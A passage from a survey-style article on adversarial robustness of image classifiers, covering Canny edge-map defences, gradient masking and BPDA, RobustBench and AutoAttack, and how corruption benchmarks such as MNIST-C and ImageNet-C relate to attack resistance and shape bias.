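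Researchers already state budgets this way for colour photographs, where each chosen pixel may take any colour. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) allows 5 or 10 changed pixels against an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, 20 against robust ones, and up to 100 on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, its new attack succeeded in 455 cases where an existing combination of attacks failed, and failed in 263 cases where the combination succeeded. Using either one alone would therefore have missed successful attacks and made the robustness score too high.

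A fair limit on the number of flips has to be well below the number of pixels that separate one garment class from another. If a coat's zip appears as a line of 15 white pixels, then 15 flips can turn the coat's map into that of a pullover, and a classifier would be right to change its answer. An attacker who alters the scene or the photograph cannot choose edge pixels one at a time, so the test evaluates only the edge classifier, not the safety of a whole system.

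### Attacking the photograph

The other option is to have the attacker alter the photograph before edge detection, as most attackers would. The budget then applies to the photograph and keeps its usual meaning. But this choice limits what edge detection can achieve.

Let e be the edge detector and f a classifier of edge maps. Running one after the other gives f(e(x)), which takes a photograph x and returns a label. It is therefore itself a classifier of photographs, one of the many possible functions h from photographs to labels. Writing RobAcc for robust accuracy with the attacker altering the photograph,

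max over f of RobAcc(f ∘ e) ≤ max over h of RobAcc(h).

So no classifier of edge maps can beat the best robust classifier of the original photographs. It may do worse, because the detector produces the same edge map for some photographs that should have different labels. The same argument applies to any preprocessing.

Edge detection could still be useful as a defence, because the inequality compares the best classifiers that could exist, and training rarely finds those. Discarding shading and texture might help training find a more robust classifier. However, the resulting score is a score on Fashion-MNIST rather than on a new dataset, so it belongs in a comparison with adversarial training and other defences tried on the photographs. Ding and colleagues' 86.6% on edge maps and 65.3% on photographs are consistent with the inequality only because the attacker acts in a different place in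 each case.

*A Useful Taxonomy for Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks* (Smith, 2019) proposes converting both training and test images to binary edges. Smith wrote that this gives a highly robust network "because all non-visible perturbations have been removed". Smith expected that clean accuracy would fall and that only large, visible changes could still fool the network, but did not test any of these claims.

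We can check the premise on the patch of pixels from the earlier example. The top pixel of its contour had a gradient magnitude of 228, above the high threshold of 200, and the two pixels below it survived only because they were connected to it. Suppose the attacker lightens the background on the left of the contour by 7 brightness levels and darkens the garment on the right by 7. With OpenCV's smoothing weights, a little over half of this change remains next to the contour after smoothing. The horizontal gradient at the top pixel falls from 224 to about 193, and the gradient magnitude falls to about 197. No pixel in the patch now passes the high threshold, so the whole line vanishes unless the contour passes it somewhere outside the patch. The change of 7 levels is within the standard CIFAR-10 budget of 8, which is itself small enough that few viewers would notice it.

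A strong contour would survive this attack because the detector removes small changes where the edges are far from its thresholds. It amplifies small changes where the edges are close to those thresholds.

### Gradient masking

PGD would not have found that attack. It uses the gradient, which measures how the loss responds to a tiny change in each pixel. Lowering a magnitude from 228 to 227.9 leaves the edge map unchanged, so the loss doesn't move, the gradient is zero, and PGD has no direction to step in. The contour is vulnerable to a change of 7 levels, but the gradient reflects only tiny changes. Researchers call this effect gradient masking, where a model appears robust because the attack cannot get useful gradients from it.

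Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) how common masked gradients were and how to get round them. According to Smith, seven of nine defences from a leading machine learning conference that year relied on masked gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of those completely and one partially.

Their remedy for a step like Canny's is known as BPDA, for backward pass differentiable approximation. The attacker runs the real detector and the real classifier to get the loss. When working backwards from the loss to the pixels, the attacker replaces the detector with a smooth function that behaves similarly. For the threshold at 200, one could use

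s(G) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(G − 200) / 20)),

which rises gradually from 0 to 1 as the magnitude G increases. At G = 228 it equals 0.80 and has a slope of about 0.008. That slope is small and only roughly right, but PGD uses just the sign of the gradient, and the sign correctly tells it that lowering the magnitude weakens the edge. Repeated steps in that direction eventually carry the real detector across its threshold.

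### Borji's defences

Because Canny has no useful gradient, Borji tried two adaptive attacks. For the first, Borji trained a classifier on edge maps from HED, the learned detector, and attacked that system on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Five-step PGD with ε = 8/255 reduced its accuracy from 79.3% to 0.3%. Borji then passed the attacked photographs to the classifier trained on Canny edges, whose accuracy fell from 76.7% to 54.8%. For the second, Borji trained a small network to imitate Canny on MNIST digits. Attacks on the imitation succeeded, but the resulting digits had little effect on the classifier that used real Canny edges.

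These are transfer attacks, which prepare an image against one system in the hope that it will also fool another. They are weaker than BPDA because the attacker never runs the real detector while searching, and so never finds out which edges have changed. The first attack still took away 22 points, so the defence was less secure than Borji's phrase "largely robust" suggests.

In Borji's main proposal, the network receives the photograph and its edge map together, and the system recomputes the edge map from the photograph before classifying it. Training uses attacked photographs with recomputed edge maps. On Fashion-MNIST at ε = 64/255, this network had a clean accuracy of 77.1%. PGD reduced accuracy to 0.2% when the system kept the attacked edge map, but only to 69.0% when it recomputed the map. The attack could alter both the photograph and the edge map, and recomputing the map discarded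 the changes made to it directly. An attacker who knew about the recomputation would have attacked only the photograph.

Athalye and colleagues list five signs of gradient masking:

- A one-step attack does more damage than a many-step one.
- A black-box attack, made without access to the network's parameters, does more damage than a white-box one.
- An attack with an unlimited budget still fails on some pictures.
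- Increasing the budget does not increase the damage.
- Random search finds harmful changes that the gradient attack misses.

At least two of them appear in Borji's tables. On MNIST digits attacked before edge detection, a one-step attack at 64/255 left 91.8% accuracy, while 40-step PGD left 93.4%. Borji attributes this to PGD's smaller disturbance of the edges, but an attack aimed at the edges would have disturbed them more. On Fashion-MNIST, Borji also built a substitute network that imitated the full defence, attacked the substitute, and fed the resulting images to the real defence. This black-box attack left 50.4% accuracy at 64/255, while the white-box attack left 69.0%. An attacker who can see everything should never do worse than one who works through an imitation. *Auto-ART* (2026), an automated testing tool, screens models for masking before it evaluates them. Its threshold is a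 white-box/black-box discrepancy of 0.15, and the gap here is 0.186.

Some of the scores cannot be robust accuracies, because robust accuracy by definition can't exceed clean accuracy. On photographs of cats and dogs, the full defence classified 81.7% correctly without attack and 97.2% under PGD at 32/255. This is probably because the attack uses the true label to compute its changes, so the changes differ between cats and dogs, and a network trained on attacked pictures learned to predict the label from them.

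The absence of these signs does not prove that a defence is sound. *RSC-SNN* (2024) checks for the five signs in a defence that adds randomness to a network's input, and detects no masking. But *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) found a randomised defence that shows none of the five signs and still depends on masking, which was exposed by averaging the gradient over many random draws. For deterministic detectors such as Canny, a well-designed BPDA attack remains more informative than checking for these signs.

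### Robust Canny

In *Can Shape Structure Features Improve Model Robustness under Diverse Adversarial Settings?* (2021), Sun, Li and colleagues trained a classifier on the edges of Fashion-MNIST photographs and let the attacker change the photographs by up to 25/255. The attacker used BPDA wherever the edge detector had no gradient. They compared Canny with RCF, a learned detector, and with Robust Canny, their own variant. The table gives accuracy in percent.

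| Edge detector | No attack | One-step attack | 10-step PGD | 40-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCF | 90.2 | 50.1 | 3.4 | 0.2 |
| Canny | 88.3 | 67.0 | 54.1 | 40.0 |
| Robust Canny | 87.0 | 79.0 | 78.5 | 76.8 |

The Canny system kept 45% of its clean accuracy, while Borji's comparable system kept 88% at the larger budget of 32/255. The attack probably explains most of this difference, though the networks and detector settings also differ. The 40.0% may be too high, since accuracy was still falling steeply between 10 and 40 steps.

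After computing the gradient magnitudes, Robust Canny sets every magnitude below a level α to zero, and then thins the lines as usual. Sun and colleagues intended this to remove the attacker's noise early. But in the form of Canny described earlier, where thinning compares each pixel with two neighbours, the operation has the same effect as raising the thresholds to at least α. Pixels weaker than α disappear either way, and setting them to zero early doesn't change which stronger pixels survive thinning, because the stronger pixels already exceeded them. (The effect is slightly different in implementations that blend adjacent neighbours before comparing them.) The improvement from 40.0% to 76.8% therefore probably comes from stricter settings, or from the extra threshold making the substitute gradient less useful to the attacker. Sun and colleagues found that heavier smoothing and higher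 thresholds make the detector more robust, with somewhat lower clean accuracy. They also found that the edge-based systems did better than adversarial training against SPSA, an attack that needs no gradient because it estimates a direction from random trial changes. This makes the gradient explanation less likely, but doesn't rule it out.

The results across five datasets are mixed. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities' faces, and Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet. Each cell lists clean accuracy, then accuracy under 40-step PGD, in percent.

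| Dataset | Budget | Adversarial training | Edge-based system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 25/255 | 87.0 / 72.6 | 87.0 / 76.8 |
| CelebA | 8/255 | 92.8 / 81.3 | 94.5 / 82.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 76.5 / 44.2 | 79.2 / 33.1 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 4/255 | 48.1 / 22.3 | 48.2 / 19.5 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 55.5 / 30.2 | 64.1 / 22.7 |

Edges helped on the two datasets whose objects have clear outlines. On the other three, Robust Canny kept too little detail for classification, so Sun and colleagues added edges from a small trained network. On CIFAR-10, Robust Canny alone gave 67.9% clean and 36.3% robust accuracy, while the trained edges alone gave 87.1% and 0.8%. The extra detail in the trained edges raised clean accuracy, but an attacker could evidently exploit it too. The table gives the results for the two combined.

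The number of attack steps changed the ranking on CIFAR-10. Under a one-step attack, the edge-based system led adversarial training by 63.5% to 56.6%. With 10 steps the two were level, and with 40 steps the edge-based system was 11 points behind. The ranking also reversed on ImageNet. The one-step results alone could have looked like an improvement on both datasets.

### Learned detectors and medical images

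The collapse of the RCF system agrees with Cosgrove and Yuille's earlier finding for HED. A change of at most 4 brightness levels lowered HED's accuracy score from 0.775 to 0.445. Their attacks were better at creating false edges than at deleting real ones. A high-contrast outline, such as that of an animal's leg, usually survived, while the faint boundary between a mountain and the sky did not.

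Cosgrove and Yuille altered the pixels of ImageNet pictures by up to 16 levels to make the edge detector HED find edges everywhere. The changes also reduced the accuracy of ordinary classifiers with no edge detector, though the attack did not use those classifiers. The accuracy of VGG-16, the network from which HED was built, fell from 71.3% to 14.3%. ResNet-18 lost about 40 points and the much deeper ResNet-152 about 34. This drop did not occur when they scrambled the positions of the changes, so the pattern of false edges caused it, not the mere presence of noise. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that small perturbations do not affect edges.

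*Edge-Based Learning for Improved Classification Under Adversarial Noise* starts from the hypothesis that attacks leave edges relatively stable. The study trained six networks to detect tumours in brain scans, once on the scans and once on their Canny edge maps, and attacked them with a single gradient step at ε = 0.015, or about 4 brightness levels. A small CNN fell from 97% to 56% on the scans, but only from 95% to 86% on the edge maps. Results for the other networks varied widely. VGG-16 lost 63 points on scans and 4 on edge maps. InceptionV3 fell to 11% on scans and 29% on edge maps, and ResNet-50 fell to 67% on scans and 66% on edge maps. On chest X-rays, edge maps helped all six networks.

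The attack appears to have altered the edge maps themselves, after the detector had reduced them to zeros and ones. If so, rounding the pixel values would have undone it completely, and InceptionV3 would have kept its clean accuracy of 89%. The fall to 29% then shows that the network was sensitive to greys so faint that no edge detector would produce them, and the CNN's 86% is no evidence that edges protect a scan from tampering. The study also attacked scans before edge detection, which is the order that matters for tampering, and displayed the resulting edge maps. At ε = 0.04, noise that viewers could barely see in the scans was significantly more visible in the edges. The study gives no accuracy for classifying these maps, but they count against its hypothesis.

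Smith's prediction is only partly right. Classifiers that take their input from a Canny or Robust Canny edge detector are much harder to attack than ordinary networks, whose accuracy falls below 1% under 40-step PGD on all five of Sun and colleagues' datasets. But edge detection does not remove every invisible change, and how much it removes depends on the detector, its thresholds and the pictures. Robust Canny can fairly be called "highly robust" on Fashion-MNIST, where adversarial training does nearly as well, but no edge-based system can on CIFAR-10.

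### AutoAttack and RobustBench

A weak attack can make any defence look stronger than it is, so researchers have tried to standardise the attack. The most widely used standard is AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in sequence, each only on the pictures that the network has classified correctly under all the earlier ones. The first two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One raises the usual training loss, and the other raises a loss based on the margin between the correct class and the other classes, which still works when the network's outputs are very large or very small. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that leads to a particular wrong class. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random square-shaped changes and uses no gradients. The tester has no settings to choose, so cannot weaken the attack by choosing them badly.

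Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) built the public *RobustBench* leaderboard on AutoAttack. They fix the ℓ∞ budget at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, and run the evaluation independently of the people who submit a model. If someone later finds a stronger attack on a listed model, the leaderboard shows the lower score as well.

It accepts only models on which AutoAttack is likely to work, and so rules out three kinds:

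- Models whose gradients are mostly zero, for instance because they round their input. Gradient attacks fail on these, and BPDA needs a new substitute for each model, which is hard to standardise.
- Models with a random element. Their answers to the same picture can vary between runs, so even the definition of robust accuracy changes.
- Models that solve an optimisation problem for every picture, because computing gradients through that process is very difficult or very expensive.

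Croce and colleagues argue that defences of these kinds often make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust. *How many perturbations break this model?* (2022) gives evidence for this, using AutoAttack to reduce the robust accuracy of several defences that preprocess the image to 0%. That result means only that at least one harmful change exists for every image. The paper also measured how many of the possible changes succeed, and found that some of these defences do block a share of them under an ℓ∞ budget. It concludes that gradient masking does not explain the defences' whole effect.

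The first rule excludes any classifier that begins with a Canny detector. If someone ran AutoAttack on one anyway, three of its four attacks would get no gradient, and the score would depend on Square Attack alone. The rule would also exclude the rounding classifier, even though rounding provably works on binary maps. So anyone making an edge-detected benchmark can't simply adopt the leaderboard's procedure, and has to supply an adaptive attack for the detector.

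The best robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard has risen from about 66.6% in 2021 to the 75.28% given earlier. Bunzel lists a best model for ImageNet with 62.12% robust and 78.80% clean accuracy, and one for CIFAR-100, a 100-class relative of CIFAR-10, with 44.78% robust and 75.13% clean accuracy. The newest model in Bunzel's data dates from 2024. Bunzel ranks a model by Amini and colleagues first on CIFAR-10, while *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks one by Bartoldson and colleagues first, perhaps from an older copy of the leaderboard. Published scores don't always follow the standard procedure. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* leaves out FAB because it was much less effective on the models tested, and uses a quarter of the CIFAR-10 test images, which puts its figures about half a percentage point above the leaderboard's.

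Lorenz, Strassel and colleagues (2021) argue in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* that the attacks are unrealistic. They found that AutoAttack at 8/255 alters pictures so strongly that even simple programs detect the tampering almost perfectly. Other attacks succeed about as often and are harder to detect, so a real attacker would prefer them. The objection matters for a system that screens its input, but robust accuracy is defined to measure only whether a harmful change exists within the budget. Croce and colleagues themselves concede that robustness to small ℓp changes is necessary but not sufficient, since an attacker might instead shift the colours or distort the shape.

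It is also not settled which attacks are strongest. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared more than 100 implementations of gradient attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models. It gave every attack the same maximum number of queries and scored each by how close it came to the best result any of them achieved. Only a few attacks consistently beat the rest, and bugs kept many others from finding better solutions or from running at all. The ranking is based on photographs and models with usable gradients, so its top attacks may do badly on binary maps or on models that first apply a Canny edge detector. Testers in those settings should run several different attacks and count an image as safe only if all of them fail.

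## Does a good score on transformed images mean that a model resists attack?

A corruption benchmark such as MNIST-C uses the same altered pictures for every model, whereas an attacker looks for an alteration that fools one particular model. A model can therefore score well on the benchmark and still fail under attack, so a good score is sometimes less informative than a bad one. In several experiments, benchmark scores and scores under attack moved in opposite directions.

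### Random noise and deliberate attack

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, treat corruption robustness as an average and adversarial robustness as a worst case. For a set of corruptions C, a model's corruption robustness is

E [ P( h(c(x)) = y ) ], where E averages over the corruptions c in C

and P is the share of pictures that the model h classifies correctly. If every corruption stays within the attacker's budget, any corrupted picture that the model gets wrong is also a successful attack. Robust accuracy then cannot be higher than accuracy on the corrupted pictures, but it can be much lower. Many corruptions exceed the usual budgets by a wide margin, and in that case neither score limits the other.

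Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, calculate how far apart the average and the worst case can be. They begin with a linear classifier, which separates two classes with a flat boundary. Gaussian noise adds an independent random amount, with standard deviation σ, to every pixel value. If the classifier gets a fraction μ of the noisy copies of a picture wrong, the ℓ2 distance from the picture to its nearest error is

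d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹(μ) is the point on the standard bell curve with a fraction μ of the area to its left. With σ = 0.1 and μ = 1%, the nearest error is 0.23 away. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 picture is 0.1 × √3,072 ≈ 5.54 away, more than 20 times as far. Noise moves the picture in a random direction, mostly parallel to the boundary, while an attacker heads straight for it.

Now suppose every picture is 0.4 from the boundary. The formula gives an error rate of about 3 in 100,000, so the classifier would probably label 10,000 noisy test pictures without a mistake. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 could still fool it on every picture.

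Neural networks aren't linear, but the formula still predicted the distance to the nearest error fairly well when Ford and colleagues tested it on five networks trained on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. Poor accuracy in noise is therefore a warning sign. Ford and colleagues also tested several published defences that had already been found to rely on masked gradients, and none improved accuracy in noise.

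A low score on noisy images can wrongly suggest that a network is vulnerable to attack if the network is far from linear. The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues resists ℓ∞ attacks far better than an ordinary network, but it scored 78.2% on images with strong Gaussian noise (σ = 0.3), while an ordinary network scored 96.9%.

### MNIST-C

Mu and Gilmer chose 15 of 31 candidate corruptions for MNIST-C. They tested their ordinary network and three adversarially trained ones. Network A comes from Mądry and colleagues. Networks B and C share a different design, but B was trained against PGD and C against attacks generated by a separate network. The table gives accuracy in percent, starting with the corruptions on which C did worst relative to the ordinary network.

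| Corruption | Ordinary | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 97.32 | 44.64 | 10.36 | 31.03 |
| Impulse noise (scattered extreme pixels) | 95.20 | 57.47 | 55.72 | 50.26 |
| Fog | 91.68 | 65.21 | 50.08 | 62.31 |
| Stripe (a vertical band of inverted pixels) | 91.47 | 62.54 | 80.20 | 76.31 |
| Zigzag lines | 91.79 | 70.09 | 76.00 | 82.07 |
| Dotted line | 98.09 | 93.15 | 88.92 | 91.55 |
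| Scale | 96.01 | 85.93 | 91.91 | 92.30 |
| Spatter | 97.76 | 96.00 | 95.57 | 95.96 |
| Rotation | 93.73 | 91.51 | 91.45 | 92.52 |
| Motion blur | 93.67 | 93.53 | 92.42 | 92.95 |
| Shear | 97.68 | 97.02 | 97.36 | 97.39 |
| Shot noise | 98.26 | 98.05 | 98.16 | 98.38 |
| Glass blur | 94.01 | 93.93 | 94.19 | 94.74 |
| Translation | 56.33 | 53.75 | 60.36 | 58.88 |
| Canny edges | 67.17 | 79.76 | 80.54 | 82.62 |
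| *No corruption* | 99.22 | 98.40 | 98.45 | 98.93 |
| *Published average* | 91.21 | 80.06 | 78.86 | 81.14 |

The published averages include the uncorrupted digits as a sixteenth row. Over the 15 corruptions alone, the ordinary network averages 90.68% accuracy and the others average between 77.55% and 79.95%. Either way, adversarial training made the networks much worse on this benchmark.

Canny edges are the only corruption on which all three adversarially trained networks beat the ordinary one, by 13 to 15 points. Someone who tested only on edge maps would conclude that adversarial training helps with unfamiliar images, even though the full benchmark supports the opposite conclusion.

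Most of the difference in the averages comes from the first five rows. Without them, the four networks average between 88.3% and 89.7%, and C is slightly ahead of the ordinary network. The rounding that A in effect learned explains some of its failures. If brightening or fog raises the black background above 0.5, rounding turns it white and the digit disappears. A Canny map contains only black and white, so rounding leaves it unchanged. This explains why A can handle edge maps, but not why it does better on them than the ordinary network.

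The average therefore depends heavily on which transformations the maker includes and how much weight each gets. For C to overtake the ordinary network, edge maps would need about 45% of the weight instead of one fifteenth. Networks with similar averages can also have very different weaknesses. ABS, which Schott and colleagues designed to resist attacks on MNIST, averages 82.46%, close to C's 81.14%. But ABS scores 98.08% on brightened digits and 24.39% on striped ones, while C scores 31.03% and 76.31%.

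The choice of formula matters too. Mu and Gilmer also report a relative error, which divides the increase in a network's error on each corruption by the ordinary network's increase:

relative error = (error on corrupted digits − error on clean digits) / (the same difference for the ordinary network).

Relative error is the average of this ratio over the 15 corruptions, multiplied by 100, so lower is better. On brightened digits, the ordinary network's error rises by 1.90 points and B's by 88.09, a ratio of 46. This one corruption accounts for more than half of B's score of 579. On edge maps, the ordinary network's error rises by 32 points and B's by 18, a ratio of 0.56, which hardly affects the average. The formula also changes the ranking. C has a higher average accuracy than A but a worse relative error, 497 against 449.

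### Training on the corruptions

Mu and Gilmer's fine-tuning experiment tested whether training on some corruptions prepares a network for others. They took the ordinary network and trained it further in three ways. Training on one corruption and testing on the same one gave an average of 99.15%, and training on all 31 together gave 97.60%. Training on 30 and testing on the remaining one gave only 92.58%, compared with 91.21% before any further training. (These averages also include uncorrupted digits. The text of the paper gives slightly different figures, with a rise from 90.4% to 91.7% for the held-out corruption.)

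Even that small gain comes from shifted digits alone, on which accuracy rose from 56.33% to 87.39%, perhaps because some of the other corruptions also move parts of the digit. Over the remaining 14 corruptions, average accuracy fell from 93.1% to 92.5%, with larger drops on striped digits (91.47% to 75.36%) and rescaled digits (96.01% to 85.40%). A high score after training on the benchmark's own corruptions is therefore weak evidence that a model can handle unfamiliar corruptions, and even weaker evidence that it can resist an attacker who can choose from all permitted changes.

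### ImageNet-C

ImageNet-C, by Hendrycks and Dietterich, was the model for MNIST-C. It applies 15 kinds of noise, blur, weather and digital distortion to the ImageNet validation pictures, each at five levels of severity, which makes 75 altered versions. Its makers discourage training on these corruptions and ask anyone who does so to report it. For each corruption c, they add up a model's error rates over the five levels and divide by the total for AlexNet, an older network:

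corruption error = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (the same sum for AlexNet).

The mean corruption error is the average over the 15 corruptions, in percent. Stylised training made little difference to this score in the experiments of Geirhos and colleagues. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and ResNet-50 scores 76.7. But ResNet-50 is also much better on clean pictures, with an error rate of 23.9% against AlexNet's 43.5%. When Hendrycks and Dietterich subtracted the clean error, the newer networks no longer looked more robust than AlexNet.

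Testing at several severity levels shows where a model begins to fail. Ford and colleagues tested an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one on the CIFAR-10 version of the benchmark. At the mildest reduction in contrast, the ordinary network's accuracy was 94.7% and the adversarially trained network's was 86.7%. At the most severe, the figures were 85.7% and 55.3%. MNIST-C has only one level, so the size of such a gap depends on which level its creators chose.

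Even the file format can affect the result. Ford and colleagues trained an ImageNet network on noisy images. It scored 57% on the most severe Gaussian noise when they added the noise in memory, but 10% on the published copies, which are lightly compressed JPEG files.

Hendrycks and Dietterich also give direct evidence that stability under ordinary changes does not imply resistance to attack. They made sequences of pictures that change slightly from one frame to the next, for example by tilting or brightening, and counted how often a network's answer changed. A defence called Adversarial Logit Pairing made the answers considerably more stable, although attackers had already bypassed it.

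### Adversarial training on CIFAR-10

Adversarial training lowered the average score on corrupted MNIST images but raised it on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, where Ford and colleagues measured 76.3% for an ordinary network and 80.9% for an adversarially trained one. The gain came mainly from noise and some kinds of blur. Accuracy rose from 51.1% to 80.2% on glass blur but fell from 90.4% to 72.7% in fog.

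A third network, trained on images with mild Gaussian noise, averaged 81.2% on the corrupted images. This was slightly higher than the adversarially trained network's score, even though adversarial training gave better protection against attacks.

These comparisons are experiments in that the researchers changed the training and observed the result, though with only one network of each kind. They can show that adversarial training affects corruption scores, but not that resistance to attack is the cause, because adversarial training also changes other things about a network.

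### Stylised, saturated and shuffled pictures

A popular explanation for both kinds of robustness is that robust networks rely more on shape and less on texture. In *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhang and Zhu (2019) tested whether adversarial training has this effect. They trained 11 networks on each of three datasets: CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet and Caltech-256, a collection of photographs in 257 categories. Nine were adversarially trained, one was ordinary, and one was an ordinary network undertrained to lower its clean accuracy.

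They then tested the networks on transformed pictures that none of the networks had trained on. They used style transfer and Ding and colleagues' saturation formula to weaken texture, and patch shuffling to break up shape. The table gives some of their results for Tiny ImageNet, in percent. Budgets are in brightness levels out of 255. The last three columns count only pictures that the network classified correctly before the transformation.

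| Training | Under 40-step PGD | Stylised | Heavily saturated | Shuffled 2 × 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.01 | 7.25 | 1.93 | 66.73 |
| One-step attacks, budget 8 | 0.01 | 15.07 | 5.82 | 57.42 |
| One-step attacks, budget 4 | 0.13 | 20.22 | 20.14 | 50.68 |
| PGD, budget 1 | 0.18 | 18.31 | 10.81 | 60.19 |
| PGD, budget 4 | 6.87 | 20.51 | 22.65 | 49.54 |
| PGD, budget 8 | 14.25 | 18.81 | 33.96 | 41.08 |

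All nine adversarially trained networks did better than the ordinary one on stylised pictures and worse on pictures shuffled in a 2 × 2 grid. The undertrained network did no better than the ordinary one on stylised pictures, so lower clean accuracy does not explain the difference. Zhang and Zhu conclude that adversarial training makes networks rely more on shape. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) also found that adversarially trained networks do better than ordinary ones on stylised pictures and silhouettes.

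A good score on stylised pictures does not imply resistance to attack. The network trained on one-step attacks with a budget of 8 scored twice as high on these pictures as the ordinary network, yet PGD attacks reduced the accuracy of both to almost zero. Networks trained against PGD with budgets of 1 and 8 had nearly the same accuracy on stylised pictures (18.31% and 18.81%), but their accuracy under attack was 0.18% and 14.25% respectively. On Caltech-256, raising the training budget from 1 to 8 increased accuracy under attack from 1.70% to 31.16% but lowered accuracy on stylised pictures from 22.07% to 19.75%.

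Accuracy on heavily saturated pictures is a better guide to accuracy under attack. Among the networks trained against PGD, the two rose steadily together, probably because adversarially trained networks already rely little on fine differences in shade. The network trained on one-step attacks with a budget of 4 is an exception, scoring 20.14% on saturated pictures but only 0.13% under attack.

The design supports the claim that adversarial training changes what networks rely on, because the architecture and starting point stayed the same within each dataset. It does not show that relying more on shape makes a network resist attack, and the networks trained on one-step attacks are evidence against that.

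### Training on edge maps

*Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* tested the claim of Geirhos and colleagues that shape bias makes networks more robust. The researchers increased shape bias in different ways in ResNet-18 networks, using 20 ImageNet classes. They trained the networks first on altered pictures, then on a mixture of altered pictures and photographs. All the networks reached about 87% accuracy on ordinary photographs.

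The table shows how often each network chose the shape or the texture in 100 of the mixed shape-and-texture pictures from Geirhos and colleagues. The last column gives average percent accuracy on the ImageNet-C corruptions.

| Altered pictures in training | Shape answers | Texture answers | Accuracy on corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 64.69 |
| Stylised edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 78.96 |
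| Stylised photographs | 34 | 2 | 77.64 |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 62.01 |
| Stylised edge maps | 55 | 6 | 71.81 |
| Edge maps, then stylised photographs | 62 | 5 | 71.55 |

Training on edge maps quadrupled the number of shape answers but slightly lowered accuracy on corrupted pictures. The network had certainly learned to use edges, since it classified 77.9% of edge maps correctly, compared with 18.5% for the ordinary network. Across the six networks, shape answers and accuracy on corrupted pictures were almost unrelated. Their rank correlation was about −0.14, on a scale from −1 (the two measures rank the networks in opposite orders) to 1 (they rank them in the same order).

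Style transfer separates the networks much better. All four networks trained on stylised pictures scored above 71%, and the other two scored below 65%. The researchers conclude that varied styles improve robustness and that shape bias is largely a by-product. On corrupted pictures, training on edge maps also did no better than ordinary training with ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and MobileNetV2.

Because the researchers controlled the training, their results show that raising shape bias is not enough to improve corruption robustness. Shape could still have some benefit, since training on edge maps may have done some other harm that cancelled it. The study did not include any adversarial attacks.

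### Comparing many networks

Larger surveys cover more kinds of model but are less able to show cause. In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) tested 76 networks and 14 people. They added noise at one scale of detail at a time, from broad blotches to fine grain, and measured how much noise brought accuracy down to 50%. People were sensitive to noise over a range of about one octave, in which the finest detail is twice as fine as the coarsest. The networks' ranges were 2.3 to 6 octaves wide.

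Three measures of this sensitivity (the width of the range, its centre and its peak) together accounted for 51% of the variation in shape bias across the 76 networks. They also accounted for 66% of the variation in accuracy under attack, but only among the adversarially trained networks. The PGD attack used a perturbation budget of 0.1, more than six times the usual one for ImageNet, and left most of the other networks with so little accuracy that there was little variation to explain.

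Networks with a narrower range had more shape bias, but among adversarially trained networks, those with a wider range resisted attack better. Subramanian and colleagues nevertheless suggest that narrowing the range might make networks more robust. Their adversarially trained networks differ only in the strength of the training, so comparing them shows that stronger adversarial training widens the range, but whether the width itself affects robustness remains open.

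Differences in architecture can distort comparisons between models, so *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) compares 48 ResNet-50 networks that differ only in training. Accuracy under PGD attack had no significant rank correlation with most of the other benchmarks. Within one series of adversarially trained networks, accuracy under attack rose from 18.88% to 64.30% as the training became stronger, while accuracy on ImageNet-C hardly changed (40.90% and 40.82%). When the training was made even stronger, accuracy on ImageNet-C fell to 34.60%.

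Their attack was mild, with a budget of half a brightness level, because larger changes defeat ordinary networks too easily. Each step was four times the size of the budget. Steps this large may have missed some harmful changes, so the accuracies under attack could be too high.

Shape bias did not predict robustness in any simple way either. Among the adversarially trained networks, resistance to attack was highest at a shape bias of about 0.5 and lower above and below that value. A rank correlation can miss a curve like this because it measures only how consistently one quantity rises or falls with another. Among the other networks, shape bias had a moderate correlation only with accuracy on sketches, artworks and stylised pictures. Gavrikov and Keuper say their data can neither prove nor rule out a causal link. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026), a paper on corruption robustness, cites their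 study as evidence that several assumptions linking such biases to robustness do not hold.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared 326 publicly available models and found a correlation of 0.61 between shape bias and corruption robustness. These models differ in size, architecture and training data, which may explain why the result seems to contradict the edge-map experiment. Larger models tended to score higher on both measures. If the relationships are roughly linear, holding the number of parameters fixed lowers the correlation to about 0.5, and differences in training data may account for some of the remaining correlation.

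Resistance to attack had a correlation of only 0.17 with shape bias and 0.01 with corruption robustness. The second figure is surprisingly low, because more accurate models tended to resist both attacks and corruptions better, which alone should have produced a positive correlation. With clean accuracy held fixed, and again assuming roughly linear relationships, the correlation between attack resistance and corruption robustness is about −0.4. Among equally accurate models, the one with the best corruption score may therefore be one of the easier ones to attack.

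## Can people still recognise the transformed images, and how do current models compare?

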